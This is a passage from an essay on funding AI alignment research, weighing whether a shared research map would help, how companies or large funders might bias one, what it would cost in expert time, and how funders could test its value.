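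Reserving money for work outside the map only partly helps, because researchers who need grants may still reshape their projects to fit the map. Funders could check for this by counting the proposals for outside work they receive each year. If that number fell while total applications rose, the map would probably be discouraging unusual ideas.

The large AI companies might also steer a map towards their own interests, as Intel may have done with the chip roadmaps. They already help pay for public research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says OpenAI's money is meant to support ideas from outside the leading companies. The winning projects do include one by the non-profit LawZero on Scientist AI, which takes a very different approach from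 the companies' own.

Companies could unintentionally narrow a shared map, because their researchers might include only the work they know. Resolution believes that company safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Leaving companies out would still be a mistake, because they see failures in their strongest models before anyone else does. A reasonable compromise would be to let them submit evidence but give them only a minority of the votes on what the map includes.

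The largest philanthropic funder could have just as much influence. Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's review of the field and funds many of the groups in it. If it also paid for the map, researchers who depended on its grants might hesitate to criticise the result. Several funders should therefore share the cost, and the mapmakers should publish any dissenting views.

### The case for having no shared map

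Alignment research might do better without a shared map. In Kitcher's model, researchers divide themselves between methods almost perfectly without anyone planning it, so a directory of who works on what might be enough. Separate organisations with private plans are also less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Resolution is trying to preserve some of this variety internally by giving its research directors substantial freedom over what they study and whom they hire.

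A map would also take time from people who are already in short supply. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and Resolution reports a shortage of experienced researchers to start new organisations. If 20 experts each spent four weeks on an edition and editions came out every five months, the map would use almost four years of expert time each year. A field with more than $1 billion a year could afford that, but much of the work would fall on its most experienced people.

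These arguments are strongest against an official map that everyone has to follow, and weaker against a few small, competing maps, which would leave funders free to disagree. A serious disadvantage of private plans is that outsiders cannot challenge their assumptions or learn from their failures. If ARIA had not explained its change of course, other funders might still be paying for AI capabilities that companies were about to develop anyway.

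Funders could test whether a map is worth the effort before they pay for a large one. They could give two groups of grantmakers the same 50 proposals, but only one group a map of the debate safety case. If both groups chose mostly the same projects, the map would have made little difference. If they chose differently, independent reviewers could check whether the group with the map had noticed real dependencies or had merely favoured the projects that appeared on it.
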